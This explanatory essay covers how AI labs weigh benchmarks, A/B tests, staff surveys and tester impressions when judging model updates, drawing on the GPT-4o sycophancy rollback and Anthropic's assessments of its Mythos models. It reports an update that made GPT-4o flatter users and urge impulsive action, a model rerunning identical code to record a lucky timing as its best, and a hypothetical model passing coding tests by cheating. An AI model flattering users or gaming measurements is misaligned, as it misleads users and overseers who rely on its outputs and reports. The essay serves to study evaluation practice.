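A reserved budget can also keep a method going when it doesn't work. After two quarters, the new method in the table has added 6 points, while a poor method that adds 2 points every quarter would have added 4. Test error could easily hide that difference, and the people who chose the method have an incentive to ask for more time.

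Pachocki says that a research organisation normally tries not to focus too much on the quality of its current model. But OpenAI's models now do so much of its research work that a better model speeds up everything else. A quick improvement to the current model can therefore have lasting value, which makes it harder to argue for keeping computing power on a project that is slow to show results.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

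In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, when its tests and some of its testers disagreed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update, which combined several changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an additional reward in reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to please users at the expense of helping them.

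OpenAI's offline evals, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and looking at their ratings, preferences and usage. These users seemed to like it. Internal experts had meanwhile talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

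OpenAI decided to launch, starting the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completing it the next day. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

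OpenAI now says that launching was "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the evals and the A/B test over the vibe checks. The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which training had just rewarded the model for earning. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well in both, so the test was not an independent check on the training.

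It doesn't follow that testers are usually right. People hear about the unease that came before a failure, but seldom about unease that came to nothing. Suppose that 5% of updates have a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. When they feel uneasy, the chance that the update is faulty is

$$\frac{0.05\times0.8}{0.05\times0.8+0.95\times0.2}\approx 0.17.$$

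The fault is now more than three times as likely as before, but the testers' alarm is still probably false. A lab in this position should take a few days to find out what bothers the testers, rather than cancel the update or ignore them. OpenAI could have asked them for examples and turned those into a test, perhaps by having users announce bad plans and counting how often each version endorsed them.

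After the withdrawal, OpenAI gave qualitative evidence more weight. It committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a rough measurement or a tester's impression. It also promised tests for sycophancy and planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try new versions and comment on them.

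### How Anthropic judged models that had outgrown its tests

Anthropic's safety policy requires it to ask whether a new model could replace all of its research staff or double the pace of AI progress. The answer affects what precautions the company takes and how much research it can sensibly give the model. Anthropic used to settle the question with a set of automated research tasks, because a model that failed them could clearly do neither. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had passed almost every threshold in the set, so Anthropic had to rely on other evidence.

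Part of that evidence came from the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Anthropic compared how fast its best models had improved before and after a chosen breakpoint. The later rate was 2.00 times the earlier one with the breakpoint at Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.86 times at Opus 4.5 and 4.28 times at Opus 4.6, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method. The highest figure depends on Mythos Preview, the only model after Opus 4.6. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its position on the index uncertain.

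Even a clear acceleration would not have shown what caused it. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the advances it could identify and concluded that AI had not given them significant help. The interviews were its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support in public, because the details were sensitive.

Anthropic also surveyed 18 of its staff. One thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as happened in an earlier survey, but it did not do so.

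The staff's experience of working with Mythos Preview counted most. The official responsible for the safety policy talked to employees, watched how research was going, and judged that the model was not close to replacing senior researchers. Anthropic acknowledges that the basis for this judgement is "inherently difficult" to make legible to others, but it published some examples. In one, the model had been making a program faster and then ran about 160 further experiments. Most of them reran identical code to try to get a faster timing by chance, and the model recorded one outlier as its new best. A careful researcher would not do this, but a lab makes the same mistake when it tests many equally good models and believes the highest score.

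Several staff members initially reported that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it investigated only the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

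By September, when Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, it had stopped running the old tasks. Its *System Card* (2026) again treats daily use as the most important evidence. On the index, the new model was on roughly the same trend as the others since Mythos Preview. Anthropic now thinks the April jump was a one-time event, which is a good reason not to plan around a slope that depends on one model.

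In CoBench, an internal Anthropic test, a model receives a past snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers solved. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, although staff thought it was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that the test may have understated Mythos 5.1's ability because the model ran shorter investigations. That is plausible, and the company could check by making the model investigate for longer. If a lab explains away every score that contradicts its staff without checking, it won't discover when the staff are wrong.

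### How much faster do the researchers work?

Anthropic also asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. Their answers varied widely and averaged about four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that the company did not say what it meant by productivity, exactly what it asked or how long people spent answering.

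Estimates of how much AI speeds up work depend heavily on how speedup is defined. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make a chart in 5 minutes that would otherwise take 100. The researcher is 20 times faster at making charts, but the chart may be worth very little if nobody would have made it by hand. Redwood Research prefers to ask how much faster everyone at the company would have to work, without AI, to get as much done as they do with it. Its guess, made with low confidence, was about 1.55 times.

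Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, started from output instead. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI speeds up nothing else, a standard economic model puts the gain in their total output at

$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.8.$$

The exponent is the share of time that coding used to take. The estimate is too high if the code is padded or barely useful. If AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, the real increase in code is 4.4 times rather than eight, and output rises about 2.1 times. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5. Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

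Research also needs computing power, so AI progress speeds up by less than the researchers do. Redwood Research assumes that about two-thirds of progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from larger training runs. If researchers work $x$ times as fast and have the same computing power, its formula for the pace of progress is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}x^{0.55}+\tfrac{1}{3}.$$

| Estimate | How much faster researchers work | Pace of AI progress by this formula |
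|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff survey | 4 times | 1.8 times |
| Kwa | 2.5 times | 1.4 times |
| Redwood Research | 1.55 times | 1.2 times |

All three results are below the doubling in Anthropic's policy. But Redwood Research considers an exponent of 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with that exponent the survey's figure gives 2.1, so the accuracy of the staff's estimates matters. METR suspects that they overestimated, and it had earlier found developers who believed AI sped them up when it had slowed them down. Anthropic thought that doubling the pace would take a gain about ten times larger than the one it observed, whereas under Redwood Research's formula researchers would need to work only 5.3 times as fast. Better surveys cannot settle that part of the disagreement, because it is about how much progress depends on researchers' time.

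### Checking the judges

Staff surveys can have faults as serious as those of a bad benchmark. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined an earlier survey about Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had relied heavily on this survey, which had only 16 respondents. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. Respondents also read at the start that the survey was one of the company's main inputs for ruling a dangerous level of ability in or out.

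Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose first answers implied a higher risk. Four of them then gave the reassuring answer, and one never answered the question directly. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had read only summaries of the conversations. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use. A lab deciding whether to release a model does not yet have evidence from public use.

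Colleagues also use the model for similar work, hear the same stories about it and work for the company that made it. Asking 160 of them instead of 16 would not remove a bias they share.

A lab can reduce some biases with blind comparisons, in which reviewers don't know which model wrote which answer, as on Chatbot Arena. This stops an engineer who has spent a year on the new model from deliberately favouring it, unless they recognise its style. Blinding doesn't stop reviewers from preferring flattering answers, so they need a more specific question than which answer they like, such as which one corrected the user's mistake.

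A private held-out test is one that the people choosing the training data never see. CoBench shows how a lab can keep making new items for such a test, by turning faults its engineers fix into questions whose answers are not on the web. The lab has to use the test sparingly, or the test will become another target to optimize for.

Staff can also write down their predictions before the results arrive. Suppose a researcher gives a probability $p$ that a change will help, and $o$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average of $(p-o)^2$ over many predictions, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Someone who always says 80% scores 0.16 if the changes help 80% of the time, but 0.28 if they help only 60% of the time, which is worse than always saying 50%. After a few dozen training runs, the lab would start to learn whose confidence to trust. It could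 check testers' unease about updates in the same way, but if it blocks an update, it won't find out whether the unease was justified.

Written predictions would also help with slow research projects. When a lab reserves computing power for a method, it can record the gain it expects, the date it expects it by, and the result that would make it stop. If everyone can read that record, the team will find it harder to ask for another six months.

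Outside evaluators have less reason than employees to want a particular answer, but they depend on the lab for access. METR had ten business days to test Mythos 5.1, and much of its information came from Anthropic. It found the model especially strong on tasks with clear measures of success, but below expert level on research that needed more judgement, which matched what an Anthropic researcher had said in an interview. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review of the Opus 4.6 survey, though it removed nothing. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) worked without payment and drafted its own summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR also points readers to a later assessment of research at Anthropic, for which it had much more internal information.

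Even with more access, testing could take too long. According to The Information, OpenAI's Noam Brown expects models to work for weeks or indefinitely and warns that evaluating a model could eventually take longer than training it. A lab would then have to either release some models before it finished testing them or slow its development.

### When a score and the reviewers disagree

Suppose a change in training raises a model's score on a coding benchmark from 70% to 74%. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so the new version passes 370 instead of 350. The lab also asks 40 reviewers to try both versions without knowing which is which, and 24 of them prefer the old one.

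The coding gain could be luck. If the lab treats the two scores as separate measurements, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 5.6 points either way. Comparing the versions task by task shrinks the margin to 3.0 points if their results differ on only 60 tasks, in which case the gain is probably real. If their results differ on 140 tasks, the margin is 4.6 points and the gain could still be luck.

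The reviewers' verdict is even less certain. Of the reviewers, 60% prefer the old version, with a margin of error of about 15 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 45% to 75%. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 27% of the time.

A higher coding score and unfavourable reviews may not conflict, because a model can become better at passing coding tests and worse to work with. The evidence doesn't justify dismissing the reviewers out of a preference for numbers, or dismissing the score because of what happened with GPT-4o.

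The easiest next step is to read the attempts on tasks where the versions differ. If 8 of the new version's passes came from cheating and none of the old version's did, the real lead is 12 tasks, or 2.4 points. The lab should also ask the reviewers for their reasons. If 15 of the 24 say that the new version changes code it was not asked to touch, the lab has found a probable fault and can write a test for it. If they give 24 unrelated reasons, chance becomes a more likely explanation.

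Then the lab needs more data. If 60% of people prefer the old version, a sample of 40 will detect this only about one time in five, while a sample of 200 will detect it about four times in five. The lab should recruit new reviewers, have them try requests that match what customers ask for, and count coding and conversation separately. It should also run both versions on coding tasks that nobody involved in the change has seen.

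The lab should write down how it will act on these results before they arrive. It might decide to release the new version only if that version gains at least 2 points on the hidden tasks and no more than 55% of the new reviewers prefer the old one. Suppose the gain is 3 points, but 118 of the 200 reviewers (59%) prefer the old version. Under its rule, the lab would keep the old version for general use, though it could still offer the new one to programmers if almost all the complaints are about conversation.

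Someone has to choose the 2 points and the 55%. Further tests can't settle them, because the right numbers depend on how much pleasantness the lab would give up for better code. The choice should also depend on how easily the lab can reverse its decision. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, but a lab that builds a bad change into a pretraining run may lose months of work.
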